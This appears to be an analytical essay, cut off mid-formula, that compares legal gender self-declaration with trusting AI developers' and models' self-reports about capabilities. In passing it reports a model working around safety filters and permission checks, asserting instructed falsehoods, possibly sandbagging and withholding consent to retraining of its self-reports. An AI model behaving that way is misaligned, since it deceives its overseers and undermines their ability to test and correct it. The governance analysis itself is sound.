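# Self-declaration as a model for trusting AI self-reports when the declarer gains from misreporting

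## What is being compared

Self-declaration is a procedure in which an authority accepts a person's formal statement about themselves without outside proof. Laws on legal gender are a prominent example. By early 2023, about twenty countries let people change the gender in their official records by declaring it, without confirmation from a doctor or judge, and Germany's parliament passed such a law in April 2024. AI developers also issue formal statements that most readers have to take on trust. Several leading companies publish a system card with each new model, which describes the developer's tests of the model and the safeguards around it. Models also make statements about themselves when asked what they can do or have done. How far to believe these statements is an unsettled problem in AI governance. The gender laws are a case where an authority chose to accept declarations and could then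 study the results.

### Two declarations

An adult in Germany who wants to change their entry in the civil register from "female" to "male" must notify a registry office at least three months before making the declaration there, according to the City of Mainz's *Change of gender entry and first names*. The person must also give an assurance that the new entry best fits their gender identity and that they understand the consequences, as the legal commentary in Verfassungsblog's *Zum endlich verabschiedeten Selbstbestimmungsgesetz* explains. The registrar asks for no medical report. FIM-Portal's *Erklärung über die Änderung des Geschlechtseintrags und der Vornamen Entgegennahme* (2025), the official description of the service, says that the applicant's own statement is enough and that no reasons are needed.

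The other declaration dates from 1 September 2026, when the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is for the general public, while Mythos is for vetted users. Anthropic declared in its *System Card* (2026) that the model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". A model crosses that threshold if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's reasons were that experts who worked with the model found it rarely produced new ideas and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch, and that none of them rated its help as equal to a world-leading expert's. The company added that it held this judgement with some uncertainty and had run most of the card's evaluations in-house.

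Anthropic released the successor pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026 and again declared that the model fell short of CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the conclusion but asked what higher score would have changed it.

In both scenes, somebody has to decide when, and on what conditions, it is reasonable to accept a statement from a party who knows more about the matter than they do. At the registry, acceptance is a definite act by an official. A system card has no single registrar. Its readers include regulators, customers and other researchers, and they accept it when they act as though it were true, by using the model, letting a release go ahead, or skipping a test of their own.

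### The company and the model as declarers

The registry has one declarer, the person at the desk, while the system card has two, Anthropic and the model, because Anthropic's report includes some of the model's own output. Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances and had Claude review the assessment of its own alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends). "Self-report" covers both a developer's statement about its model and a model's statement about itself, but the two need separate treatment.

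The company and the model differ in what they know. The company knows how it trained the model, which tests it ran and which it left out, and what went wrong in internal use. It can also withhold some of this information. For example, Anthropic redacted many of its measures of how much AI speeds up its own research from the public version of its August 2026 risk report. But a company can't directly see why its model behaves as it does, and has to infer this from experiments. The model might have information about its own workings that no experiment has yet revealed, but it is doubtful how reliably its answers reflect that information. In Anthropic's interviews, the concern Mythos 5.1 expressed most often was the validity of its self-reports. Its answers often included the caveat that it might be responding positively only because of its training, though that caveat is also a self-report and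 deserves the same caution.

Companies and models also face different pressures. A company earns money from a release and loses ground to competitors through a delay. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, point out that developers write these documents on aggressive commercial schedules. A model has no revenue to protect. Its closest equivalent to an incentive is training, which makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. If graders prefer reassuring answers, training will produce more of them, whether or not they are true. Instructions from whoever deploys the model add another pressure. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false more often than other recent Claude models did, when it judged that the falsehood would do little harm.

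Companies and AI models differ most in accountability. A company has assets and officers, regulators can fine it, and people it has injured can sue. Anthropic names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the regimes it has to satisfy. Nobody can fine a model, but its developer can restrict, withdraw or retrain it. Retraining is an awkward sanction because it changes the model that makes all later statements. If its answers then improve, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the model has become more truthful or has only learned which answers its graders like. In the interviews, Mythos 5.1 withheld consent most consistently for training that shapes its self-reports.

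A company's statement gains little support from its model's agreement, because the company trained the model and so the two are not independent sources.

### The terms

An attestation is a formal statement in which someone vouches for a fact and takes responsibility for it. In self-declaration the declarer makes this statement, but an outsider can also make one. For example, some test details would help someone trying to make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer omit these details from its public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

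Verification means that someone other than the declarer checks the statement. It gives the reader evidence, rather than a party to hold responsible as an attestation does. An audit verifies only a share of the statements, often picked at random, as when a tax office examines a few returns out of many. The tax office may also hold a third-party record, which is information on the same matter from someone other than the declarer, such as an employer's report of wages paid.

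The CB-2 statement rests on attestation. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, examines the evidence Anthropic published and agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold. The reviewers also found it "highly concerning" that the company had not asked third parties to verify the claim, although it had given outsiders access to a near-final version of the model to assess other risks. Their agreement shows that the published evidence supports the conclusion, but it cannot show that the evidence is complete.

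A false declaration is either a misreport, which differs from what the declarer knows or could readily find out, or an error, which is an honest mistake. Volkswagen misreported when it manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, a case McCaslin and colleagues cite as a warning to the AI industry. A developer that tests carefully and still overlooks a capability has made an error. If it skips an easy test because the result might be unwelcome and then declares the capability absent, that is a misreport. The distinction matters because penalties deter misreports but do little about errors, which call for better tests.

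Developers mostly report their models' capabilities and propensities. A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions of prompting, tools, computing budget and further training. A propensity is how often it behaves in a certain way in a given kind of situation. The CB-2 statement concerns a capability. Anthropic reports a propensity when it says that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored in internal use. That figure may not hold in other settings. Capabilities are harder to determine than the definition suggests, because changing the conditions can change what the model can do.

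Test results therefore depend heavily on elicitation, the effort made to bring out a model's best performance. A low score may come from a weak model or from too little effort in testing it. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, the model had to analyse measurements of RNA sequences and design better ones. It had two hours of tool use and an allowance of one million tokens, the small units of text that models process. The outside reviewers estimated that the human participants had had two to ten times the resources, and suspected that a larger allowance would have raised the model's score.

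It may also come from sandbagging, deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Sandbagging does occur, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) analyses it as a possible route to catastrophic harm. Poor performance alone does not prove it. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards occasionally refused hazardous biology tasks or did badly on them. Anthropic judged that this had no significant effect on its conclusions, and its monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging, but both findings are reported by the developer itself.

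### Four results and who pays for them

A statement can be true or false, and its audience can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. At the registry, only the assurance about the person's identity can be false, because the declaration itself changes the entry rather than describing it.

| Result | Change of gender entry | "The model lacks this capability" |
|---|---|---|
| True and accepted | The register fits the person's identity | The release goes ahead and users benefit |
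| True and refused | The declarer keeps an unfitting entry or has to seek outside proof | The developer loses sales; researchers and those they might help lose a useful tool |
| False and accepted | Any cost falls on people and bodies that rely on the entry; its size is in dispute | The public bears the danger; the developer pays later, if at all |
| False and refused | The register avoids a false entry, but truthful declarers share the burden of the check | The public avoids the danger; the developer bears the delay |

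Supporters and critics of the gender laws disagree mainly about the two middle rows. Supporters regard medical requirements as an intrusive and humiliating burden on every truthful applicant. They add that there is no evidence of the problems opponents predict in countries with self-declaration, such as Ireland, which has had it since 2015. Opponents, among them some feminists, fear for safety in refuges and prisons and for fairness in sport. In an expert submission to the Bundestag, the German parliament, critics objected that the bill set no substantive conditions and included no check by the state, and they expected serious problems. How much harm a false entry could do depends partly on what else depends on the entry, and the legal entry does not always decide who may use a facility.

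Excessive caution about an AI model harms users with legitimate questions, a problem Anthropic has met in its own products. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explained that the same abilities can help a researcher develop a treatment or a malicious actor develop a weapon, and that the two uses are often hard to tell apart. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests its filters blocked by about 85%. It wanted to stop turning away harmless requests, but kept work such as virology and toxicology off limits. Anthropic was adjusting a filter and nobody had refused a system card, but refusing one out of excessive caution would harm the same users. Insufficient caution would harm people who had no part in the decision, and that harm may be impossible to undo. McCaslin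 and colleagues make this point about irreversibility for models whose files anyone can download, since a developer often cannot reverse such a release.

A little arithmetic shows why these costs matter as much as the declarer's honesty. Let *p* be the probability that a statement is false, through misreport or error. Let *A* be the cost of accepting a false statement and *R* the cost of refusing a true one. Accepting has an expected cost of *pA*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. Acceptance is the cheaper course when

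*p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*).

If accepting a falsehood is as bad as refusing a truth, it makes sense to accept any statement that is more likely true than false. If it is 999 times as bad, the chance of falsehood has to be below one in a thousand. Two equally honest declarers can therefore deserve different treatment. The formula adds up losses to different people as if they were interchangeable, which is a weakness. Someone who regards recognition of gender identity as a right will not accept that the size of the loss to others settles the matter.

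There are also options between accepting and refusing a declaration. Anthropic declared that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 but still kept expanded restrictions on its use for biology. For CB-1, a lower threshold that concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, the company said it could not be fully confident either way and treated the model as having crossed it. Developers do not always give a yes or a no. OpenAI has announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and in the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) declared that the model had reached that level. Precautions such as restricting a model's use reduce *A*, and with it the confidence a reader needs before accepting the statement. They do so only if the safeguards work, and the reader often has to rely on the developer's word for that too.

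### The order of the judgement

Few authors have directly compared legal self-declaration with AI self-reports. The comparison helps separate questions that arguments about trust tend to conflate, and it suggests an order for addressing them. It does not imply that a person who changes a register entry is like a company with a product to sell.

The comparison starts with the kind of statement, because that determines what a check could find. A status-creating statement brings about the legal fact it names, whereas a fact-reporting statement is true or false of something that exists independently of it. If a statement can be false, the next question is what the declarer would gain from misreporting. Incentives give only a first estimate of how likely a misreport is. Evidence about the particular declarer can correct that estimate, and a company and a model need different evidence. An authority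 can then choose its checks and penalties, keeping the most burdensome for cases where a false statement is both likely enough and harmful enough to justify the burden on truthful declarers. The last step is an outcome study, which examines what happened after the authority accepted the declarations, including misuse, reversals and harm. If the study shows that the earlier estimates were wrong, the authority has grounds to tighten or relax the conditions.

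## How legal self-declaration works and what its outcomes show

Germany's Self-Determination Act came into force on 1 November 2024, replacing a 1980 law that required two expert reports and a court decision to change a person's registered gender. Registry offices now handle the change without assessing the applicant's gender identity. The remaining safeguards are a waiting period, a limit on repeat changes and a set of exceptions in which registered gender is not decisive.

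### The German procedure

Applicants first give notice to the registry office. The town of Naumburg provides a form for this, the *Anmeldung einer Erklärung zur Änderung des Geschlechtseintrags und der Vornamen*, on which applicants state that their gender identity differs from the entry in the register and that they know they can declare a change. They must then wait three months before making the declaration, and must make it within six months of giving notice, or the notice lapses and they have to begin again.

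Applicants make the declaration in person. According to Service Berlin's *Geschlechtseintrag und Vornamensführung ändern (nach SBGG)* (2026), the city's official guidance, they can choose "male", "female", "diverse" (the register's third category) or no entry. They also choose first names and give the assurance about their identity. The registrar checks who they are and whether the law allows them to apply. Schinkels (2023), a legal scholar who assessed the draft law, described this as a declaration without preconditions, which is accurate in the sense that applicants don't have to prove what they declare about their identity.

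An adult who changes their entry must wait a year before declaring another change. The same wait and procedure apply to returning to the old entry. Parents declare on behalf of children under 14. From 14, young people declare for themselves with their parents' consent, and a family court can step in if the parents refuse.

### Where the entry does not settle the matter

The current entry counts wherever a law refers to registered gender, with some exceptions. The bill that the government sent to the Bundestag left sports associations free to decide who competes in which category. Sauna owners and operators of women's refuges can still decide who comes in, within the limits of anti-discrimination law. The government also explained that prisons need not place people by the entry alone. Germany's states run the prisons under their own laws, and a prison can consider other inmates' safety as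 well as the needs of the person concerned.

The exception for military service applies only in an emergency. If parliament determines that the country is under attack or faces an acute threat of war, men can become liable for armed service. Someone who gives up the entry "male" during such an emergency, or in the two months before it, still counts as male for that purpose. The law removes the advantage of a false declaration when it would be greatest, and officials don't have to ask about motives. The rule also disadvantages people who declare truthfully, because it applies to everyone who declares in that period.

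Germany separates accepting a declaration from relying on it. The registrar records a change of legal gender without proof, but a prison governor or sports association can look at other evidence, such as an inmate's record of violence, before deciding what follows. A false declaration does less harm under this system because the entry alone gives access to less. However, the system also leaves the hardest decisions to bodies that may have no clear rules for making them.

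### Why legislators dropped outside proof

Supporters of the law appeal above all to dignity. *Ein Jahr Selbstbestimmungsgesetz* (Eckert, 2025), a defence of the Act one year on, calls self-determination the "gold standard" of free personal development and ties it to human dignity, on which the Federal Constitutional Court has rested its decisions in this area. Supporters also appeal to privacy, because an expert report requires a stranger to question the applicant about intimate matters. The Act also protects privacy after the change by forbidding others to reveal a person's former entry or names, with a penalty for those who do so with intent to harm.

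The reports also burdened some people more than others. From December 2018, people with variations in their physical sex development could change their entry with a declaration and a doctor's certificate. No rule covered non-binary people, who identify as neither male nor female, and in April 2020 the Federal Court of Justice directed them to the older procedure, so they too had to obtain two reports. The medical basis for requiring reports was also weakening, since the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases no longer lists being transgender as a mental illness. Saving money was a less important reason. BMFSFJ's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Selbstbestimmung in Bezug auf den Geschlechtseintrag*, an early draft from the family ministry, estimated the saving in judges' time at about €500,000 a year.

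Many supporters add that no outsider can test a person's gender identity, a claim that raises philosophical questions about authority over one's own mind. In practice, an expert can look for inconsistencies in an applicant's life history, but most of the material comes from the applicant, so the expert's report largely restates the applicant's own description.

Experts may also judge people by outward signs. *Self-declaration of legal gender status in Denmark* (Dietz, 2018), an interview study, cites criticism of psychiatrists who judge patients by their voice, hair or clothes. One woman told Dietz that a clinic had rejected her because she took medication for depression and anxiety. She stopped taking it, which made her ill. The clinic controlled access to medical treatment and had no role in legal registration, but a legal test that depends on experts could go wrong in the same way.

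Expert reports may still have been useful. A check can deter misreports even if it is bad at detecting them, because a person who only wants some advantage may not be willing to go through two assessments and a court case. But the same process also deters truthful applicants, and the state cannot easily tell whether the people it deterred were truthful.

### Safeguards in five other countries

Ireland, Denmark, Malta, Belgium and Spain also let adults change their registered gender without medical evidence, but their safeguards differ. Macfarlane (2023), a director of the British LGBT charity Stonewall, sent a comparison of such laws to a Scottish court during the Scottish government's challenge to the UK government's decision to block a self-declaration bill for Scotland. Stonewall supported the bill and compiled the comparison without advice from lawyers in each country. The Scottish government's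 earlier *Review of the Gender Recognition Act 2004* also gives an overview of such laws. The table combines these two sources with the Spanish rules and adds Germany. Except for Germany, it describes the law up to September 2023.

| Country | Waiting or reflection period | Specific offence for a false application | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Three months between notice and declaration | None | One-year wait before another declaration |
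| Ireland | None | Yes, with up to two years in prison, a fine or both | Formal declaration of a settled intention to live in the new gender for life |
| Denmark | Six months | None, but the general penal code covers false statements | Applicant must confirm the application after the wait |
| Malta | None | Yes, a fine for knowingly breaking the Act | Declaration before a notary; adults need a court order to change again |
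| Belgium | Three to six months | None | Second declaration; a prosecutor can refuse in exceptional cases |
| Spain | Up to three months between two appearances | None | Registrar must guard against misuse; returning to the old entry is possible after six months |

The Spanish period is a maximum, unlike the others. Danish applicants must wait at least six months to finish, but a Spanish registry must call applicants back within three months. This limit is meant to protect applicants from delay, and the second appearance could in principle follow soon after the first.

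Ireland and Malta have a specific offence for misreporting and no waiting time, while Denmark and Belgium have a waiting time and no specific offence. A wait gives people who are unsure a chance to reconsider, but it does little against someone who plans to misreport and is willing to wait. A criminal offence is aimed at misreports, but a prosecutor has to prove what the applicant knew or intended. That is particularly hard in Ireland, where applicants declare an intention for the rest of their lives, because someone who later changes their mind may have been truthful at the time. Lying can still be illegal where there is no specific offence, as it is under the Danish penal code.

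### What the German figures can tell

Far more people used the German law than the government had expected. The Federal Statistical Office recorded 28,364 people changing their entry between November 2024 and March 2026. These figures appear in *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Selbstbestimmungsgesetz* (2026), published by Bundesverband Trans*, a federation that campaigns for trans people's rights. The government had forecast about 4,000 procedures a year, or fewer than 6,000 over those 17 months.

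One likely reason is a backlog. The government published the outline of the new law in June 2022, so anyone who wanted to avoid the reports and court case the old law required had good reason to wait. Only 596 people changed their entry in the old law's last ten months, from January to October 2024. In the first two months after the Act came into force, 10,589 people declared, more than a third of the total so far. By March 2026 the monthly number had fallen to 722.

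However, a backlog does not explain everything. At the March rate, Germany would still record almost 8,700 changes a year, about twice the forecast. Officials based their forecast on use of the old law, which the federation argues missed people deterred by the double assessment. Non-binary people had also only recently gained access to the old procedure. The simpler procedure may also attract people for whom the change matters, but not enough to go to court. The numbers should keep falling towards the old level if the backlog is the only cause, but settle above it if the old law deterred people or the new one attracts more of them. The federation considers it too early to tell whether people are still catching up.

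None of these explanations depends on whether the declarations were true. The count includes both true and false declarations, so a fall could mean fewer of either. The breakdown by type of change is slightly more informative. In 2025, 42% of changes went from "female" to "male" and 27% from "male" to "female". Another 20% replaced "female" with "diverse" or no entry, and 9% did the same with "male". Opponents who worry about women's refuges and prisons are mainly concerned with people who move from "male" to "female", who account for roughly a quarter of the changes. The statistics don't show how many of those people misreported, if any.

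### Studies of what happened afterwards

The broadest study of misuse is *Gender self-determination actually works, study finds!* by TGEU, a European network of trans organisations that campaigns for self-determination. TGEU asked public authorities in Belgium, Denmark, Iceland, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, Norway, Portugal and Switzerland for official data and reports on regret, repeat applications, fraud and effects on services for women. It concluded that none of the fears expressed before the reforms had come true. It found no fraudulent applications, very few people who applied to return to an earlier name or gender, and no effect on shelters, hospitals or prisons. Where people did return, hostile families and surroundings were a key factor.

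TGEU's result is decent evidence against widespread, visible harm but weak evidence about how often people misreport. At least one of the nine governments would probably have heard about frequent trouble in women's shelters. But a false declaration that caused no incident would probably have gone unnoticed, because an authority that does not check declarations relies on a complaint, a court case or the declarer's own words to learn of false ones.

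Murray Blackburn Mackenzie's *Gender recognition reform and international developments* addresses this weakness. The group, which analyses Scottish policy and has argued against self-declaration, wrote it before TGEU published its study and was discussing assurances from the Scottish government. It quoted respondents to a public consultation who said the government was mistaking an absence of evidence for evidence of absence. Ireland, which the Scottish government cited most often, appeared not to have assessed the effect on women beforehand or set up systematic monitoring. In Denmark, a consultation drew nine responses and parliament passed the law in 43 days.

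The group also collected cases of harm or conflict. In one directly relevant case, a person with an Irish gender recognition certificate and convictions for ten sexual assaults and one count of cruelty to a child went to a women's prison. Other cases concern different rules. In California, 261 prisoners asked for a transfer within three months of a new law, all but six of them to women's prisons. The law required prisons to house people according to their preference, so the figure shows what happens when a declaration decides placement, which German law avoids. The cases show that serious conflicts occur, but not how often, because the group collected individual reports.

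Dietz asked how well the Danish law had worked for the people it was meant to help. The study combined legal documents with interviews of 33 people, including 15 trans and intersex people, campaigners, politicians, civil servants and two medical practitioners. Dietz found many of them through campaign groups' social media pages and interviewed them in English, so they do not represent everyone who used the law. Most welcomed self-declaration but criticised the six-month wait, the exclusion of people under 18 and the lack of any category besides male and female.

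The Danish interviews also revealed problems that application counts would not show. A Danish identity number shows whether its holder is registered as male or female, so a change of gender means a new number. Some interviewees then had trouble with social security and identity documents because computer systems could not process the change. One man had to ask his employer for a new contract and suspected that this had revealed his history. In December 2014 the health authorities made a single clinic in Copenhagen responsible for approving hormones and surgery, which made both harder to get. More than a third of the trans and intersex interviewees were unable or unwilling to go through the clinic's psychiatric assessment. Dietz did not look for misuse and offers no evidence on it either way. The study does show that people can still have much of their original problem after an authority accepts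 their truthful declaration.

### Disputed declarations

A few individual cases have shaped the debate more than any study. One arose from an ambiguity in the Spanish rules. Under the Ministerio de Justicia's *Instrucción de 26 de mayo de 2023* (2023), a registrar may ask only what is necessary to confirm that the applicant wants to change the entry. But the registrar must also prevent "fraud of law", the use of a legal rule for a purpose the legislator did not intend, and this is hard to detect without asking why the applicant wants the change.

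In 2023 the judge in charge of the civil registry in Las Palmas refused an application from an air force sergeant, the legal website notin.es reported. The sergeant had spoken of wanting promotion and of benefiting from measures that favour women. The judge's other reasons were that the sergeant showed no evident physical changes, had not asked for a new first name, still used masculine forms in social situations and knew of no support groups for trans people. The sergeant said the existing name suited both genders.

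The remark about promotion is the strongest of these signs. It is direct evidence of a purpose the law was not meant to serve, although someone can declare truthfully and also welcome an advantage that follows. The other signs are much weaker, because Spanish law does not require physical changes and plenty of truthful applicants may keep their name or never contact a support group. The sergeant could appeal to a directorate of the justice ministry. Spain has published no count of such refusals, and this one case cannot show how common they are.

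The best-known German case concerns Marla-Svenja Liebich, a far-right extremist. A court sentenced Liebich, then still registered as male, to 18 months in prison for incitement to hatred and other offences. Liebich changed the entry to "female" after the Act came into force. *Neo-Nazi Liebich Extradited to Germany* (Ellerton, 2026) reports that Liebich had long organised far-right demonstrations, protested against Pride events and called queer people "parasites". The sentence was due to begin at the women's prison in Chemnitz by the end of August 2025, but Liebich fled. Czech police made the arrest in April 2026 and handed Liebich over to Germany on 15 July.

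Liebich went first to Chemnitz but was moved almost immediately to a men's prison despite the changed gender entry, according to the South China Morning Post's *German far-right activist sent to men’s prison despite gender change* (2026). Radio Dresden's *Marla Svenja Liebig bleibt im Männerknast* reported that Liebich asked to return, but the regional court in Chemnitz refused, and Liebich remains for now in the men's prison at Zeithain. Die Sachsen News reported the decision, the latest in the case, on 3 December 2026 in *Neonazi Liebich muss im Männergefängnis bleiben*.

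The dispute over the prison is separate from the dispute over the register. IBTimes UK's *Germany Wants to Reverse Neo-Nazi Fugitive's Gender* reported that the district of Saalekreis has asked a court in Halle to restore Liebich's entry to "male" because it sees clear signs of bad faith. The court had not decided while Liebich was still on the run, according to a news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Halle Court Weighs Reversal of Fugitive Extremist’s Gender and Name Change*. German courts can grant such a request. In an unrelated case, the local court in Würzburg ordered a registry in September 2025 to correct an entry because of abuse, and a higher court has since dismissed the appeal.

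The flexibility over prison placement does not always lead to a men's prison. In July 2026, n-tv's *Verurteilter ändert Geschlechtseintrag und wird in Frauengefängnis verlegt* (2026) described the first such case in Thuringia, where a prisoner serving several years for sexual abuse had changed their gender entry while in custody and moved to a women's prison. Three days later, n-tv's *Empörung um Verlegung eines Sexualstraftäters in Frauengefängnis* (2026) reported that a judge had granted a transfer to a prisoner convicted of abusing two children but strongly criticised the result. A conviction for sexual abuse is a reason to worry about other inmates' safety, but it is not evidence that the prisoner's declaration was false, and a true declaration would not reduce the danger. Stricter checks on declarations would therefore not solve the problem of where to place dangerous prisoners.

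Such disputes also arise where outside proof is required. Austria requires an expert opinion before it changes the register, but *Gericht revidiert Geschlechtsänderung vor Haftantritt* (Kern, 2026) reported in November that an Austrian court had reversed a change made before a prison term.

### The justice ministers' request

In June 2026 the justice ministers of Germany's sixteen states asked the federal government to amend the Act, as the Christian Democratic ministers of Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Thuringia had proposed. In the resolution, Justizministerkonferenz's *Gesetz über die Selbstbestimmung in Bezug auf den Geschlechtseintrag* (2026), the ministers acknowledged the value of recognition without needlessly stigmatising hurdles. But they objected that registries and prisons sometimes face declarations that are obviously untrue, or whose seriousness is in grave doubt, and have no clear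 rules for handling them.

The ministers want a check for cases of "obvious abuse". Officials would consider only outward circumstances that they can document and that point to misuse of the procedure, never a person's inner gender identity. Legislators would have to define these circumstances, and registrars would not have to decide complicated questions of abuse themselves. The resolution does not list any such circumstances, but public statements in which someone mocks the procedure or announces a plan to exploit it would be plausible candidates.

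A check of this kind would spare most applicants, provided the definition stays narrow. The Las Palmas case shows how the definition could widen. Clothing, an unchanged name and a lack of contact with support groups can all be observed and documented, but a registrar who relies on them is judging whether an applicant seems trans enough. Timing is also ambiguous, because someone who makes a declaration shortly before a prison term may be acting tactically or may dread years in the wrong prison.

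Some critics consider the change unnecessary. In the *taz* newspaper article *Änderung des Geschlechtseintrags*, Rath (2026) argued that registries can already refuse obviously abusive declarations. The Würzburg ruling supports this, although the ministers would reply that registrars need to know in advance when they may refuse. Trans and gay organisations object that the change would place every trans person under suspicion. Two Green members of Berlin's parliament put this objection to the city's government, the Senate, which had voted for the resolution. The Senate's answer, published in *Kehrtwende beim Selbstbestimmungsgesetz* (Walter and Neugebauer, 2026), was that it knew of no case of abuse besides the prominent one. It still thought precautions sensible, so that serious cases would not discredit the law. It could not assess the effect on trans people because nobody had yet drafted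 an amendment.

The small number of known cases supports both sides to some extent. Even five proven abuses among 28,364 changes would be fewer than one in 5,000, which is a weak basis for burdening everyone else. But the known cases are those that somebody had a reason to investigate, and Liebich's public record made suspicion unusually easy. Eckert, who knew of only one case in November 2025, said that the person had volunteered the proof of abuse.

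Eckert reached a different conclusion from the ministers and proposed that the official evaluation of the Act consider a penalty for abusive declarations. A penalty would leave the procedure unchanged for truthful applicants, while a check at the registry could stop an abusive change before it takes effect. Eckert expected that abuse would often be hard to prove, as is intent to harm when someone reveals a person's former name.

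## Does the statement create a fact or report one?

When a person declares at a German registry that their entry should read "female", the declaration changes the entry. A registrar can confirm that the person followed the procedure, but the new legal status does not exist until the declaration creates it. By contrast, when Anthropic declares that a model falls short of a danger threshold, the declaration does not change what the model can do. The model's abilities already exist, so anyone with enough access can compare them with what the developer has written.

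### Statements that make themselves true

The philosopher J. L. Austin called statements of the registry kind "performatives". In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), he wrote that uttering a performative is doing something, or part of doing it. Someone who says "I do" at their own wedding, for example, is getting married. According to Austin, a performative does not describe or report anything and is neither true nor false.

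Searle (1975), in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, explained the contrast with two lists. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "bacon" when the man has bought pork chops, the detective can fix the mistake by correcting his list. The shopper can't fix the same mistake by editing his, because his list was meant to guide what he bought. A system card works like the detective's list. If the model turns out to be more capable than described, the card is wrong. Searle put statements that bring about what they state, such as declarations of war, in a separate class. They usually depend on an institution, which for a gender entry is the civil register and the law governing it.

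A statement that creates a status cannot be false, but Austin distinguished two ways it can go wrong. In a misfire, the act does not take effect. In an abuse, it takes effect although the speaker lacks the thoughts or intentions that belong to it. A German declaration made seven months after the person gave notice misfires because the notice has lapsed. An insincere declaration is an abuse in Austin's sense. If the registrar does not detect the insincerity, the new entry stands until a court orders a correction, as the court in Würzburg did.

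Applicants can be insincere because they must give an assurance about their gender identity, which exists before they visit the registry. Roßbach (2024), in *Und plötzlich selbstbestimmt*, a commentary by a supporter of the German Act, explains that the law requires this assurance in addition to the declaration itself. Searle recognised such mixed cases. An umpire who calls a player out makes a factual claim and also determines the score, so the call would still count if the umpire lied about the fact. Unlike the umpire, applicants at the registry make the declaration about themselves.

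People disagree about whether the declaration mainly creates a fact or reports one. Roßbach writes of "correcting" an entry, which implies that the person's gender came first and the register had it wrong. She therefore objects to the special rule for wartime, since trans women are still women in a war. Opponents who regard sex as a bodily fact also treat the entry as a report, but think the declaration can make it inaccurate. The law is less consistent in treating the entry as a report. It lets a trans woman count as "father" and "man" for the purpose of legal parenthood so that she can be her child's legal parent, which Roßbach criticises as a makeshift. The Federal Constitutional Court has also said that the state could stop registering gender. That would abolish a legal status without changing anyone's gender identity.

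System cards also create some facts and report others. Anthropic's decision to treat Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold, CB-1, assigns the model to a category, so it can be unwise but not false. The company also states that the model falls short of CB-2, which is a claim about the model and could be wrong. Readers can easily confuse the two kinds of statement, because "we are treating this model as safe" becomes true as soon as the company adopts the policy, whatever the model can do.

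### Authority over one's own mind

Supporters of self-declaration often rely on what philosophers call first-person authority, the special standing people have when they speak about their own minds. In the epistemic version, people usually know their own minds better than others do. In the ethical version, others owe it to people to accept what they say about their own minds, even though it might be mistaken.

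*First Person Authority* (Davidson, 1984) defends an epistemic version. Suppose someone says they believe Wagner died happy, and both speaker and listener know that the speaker holds the sentence "Wagner died happy" to be true. The listener still has to work out what the speaker means by it, and could get that wrong. The speaker does not have to interpret their own words, and someone who was usually wrong about what their own words meant would not be speaking a language. Listeners should therefore presume that sincere speakers know what they believe, though evidence of self-deception can override this presumption.

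In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran argued that people have this authority because they make up their own minds. Someone asked whether they believe it will rain looks at the sky rather than into themselves, and their answer commits them to a view they can be asked to defend. Moran contrasted this with a person who learns in therapy that they are angry with a dead parent. They may accept the therapist's evidence and be right, but they know about the anger much as an observer would.

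Talia Mae Bettcher (2009), in *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority*, argued that first-person authority is ethical. People are sometimes wrong about their own attitudes, and a friend may notice first. But overruling someone's account of their own attitudes wrongs them, because it takes over a role that belongs to them. Bettcher applied this to gender identity, understood as a person's sense of who they are and what matters to them. The argument suits self-declaration laws because it doesn't require every applicant to be right. It leaves open how much else should follow from the declaration. For example, a critic can agree that nobody else should speak for a prisoner's identity and still think that the prison governor should decide where to house the prisoner.

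None of these arguments gives a company authority over what its model can do. A system card describes a product, so the company speaks as a manufacturer, whose expert claims a good test can overturn. Bettcher's argument doesn't help the company, because an inspector who doubts a carmaker's emissions figures isn't taking over anyone's role in saying who they are. Companies do have something like Moran's authority over their own policies. If a developer announces that it will not release a model above some threshold, it states a decision that only it can make, although it may be lying or may later change its mind.

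When a model writes "I can't break into this network", the statement is in the first person, but it is about an ability, and even people have no special authority over their own abilities. Someone who sincerely says they can swim may get into the water and find that they can't. Models also often phrase a refusal as "I can't help with that", which looks like a report of inability even when the model could do the task but was trained to decline.

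Statements about a model's preferences or feelings are harder to classify. Davidson's presumption covers sincere speakers, but training and instructions shape what a model writes about itself so strongly that its sincerity is in question. How much models know about their own states is an empirical question. Bettcher's argument would apply only if a model had its own point of view and could be wronged when others overruled it, which philosophers dispute. Even then, the argument would protect a statement such as "I would rather not do this" but not a claim to be harmless, which would still need testing.

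### "Cannot" under which conditions?

One objection to treating any AI self-report as a report of fact is that there may be no stable fact for it to match. A model's results change with the wording of the prompt, the tools it has, its computing budget and any later training.

Technical definitions of capability take this variation into account. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a capability belongs to a model together with a set of questions *Q* and a set of prompts *P*. Let *m*(*q*, *p*) be the model's score on question *q* with prompt *p*. The model has the capability if

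average of *m*(*q*, *p*) over *Q* and *P* ≥ *τ*,

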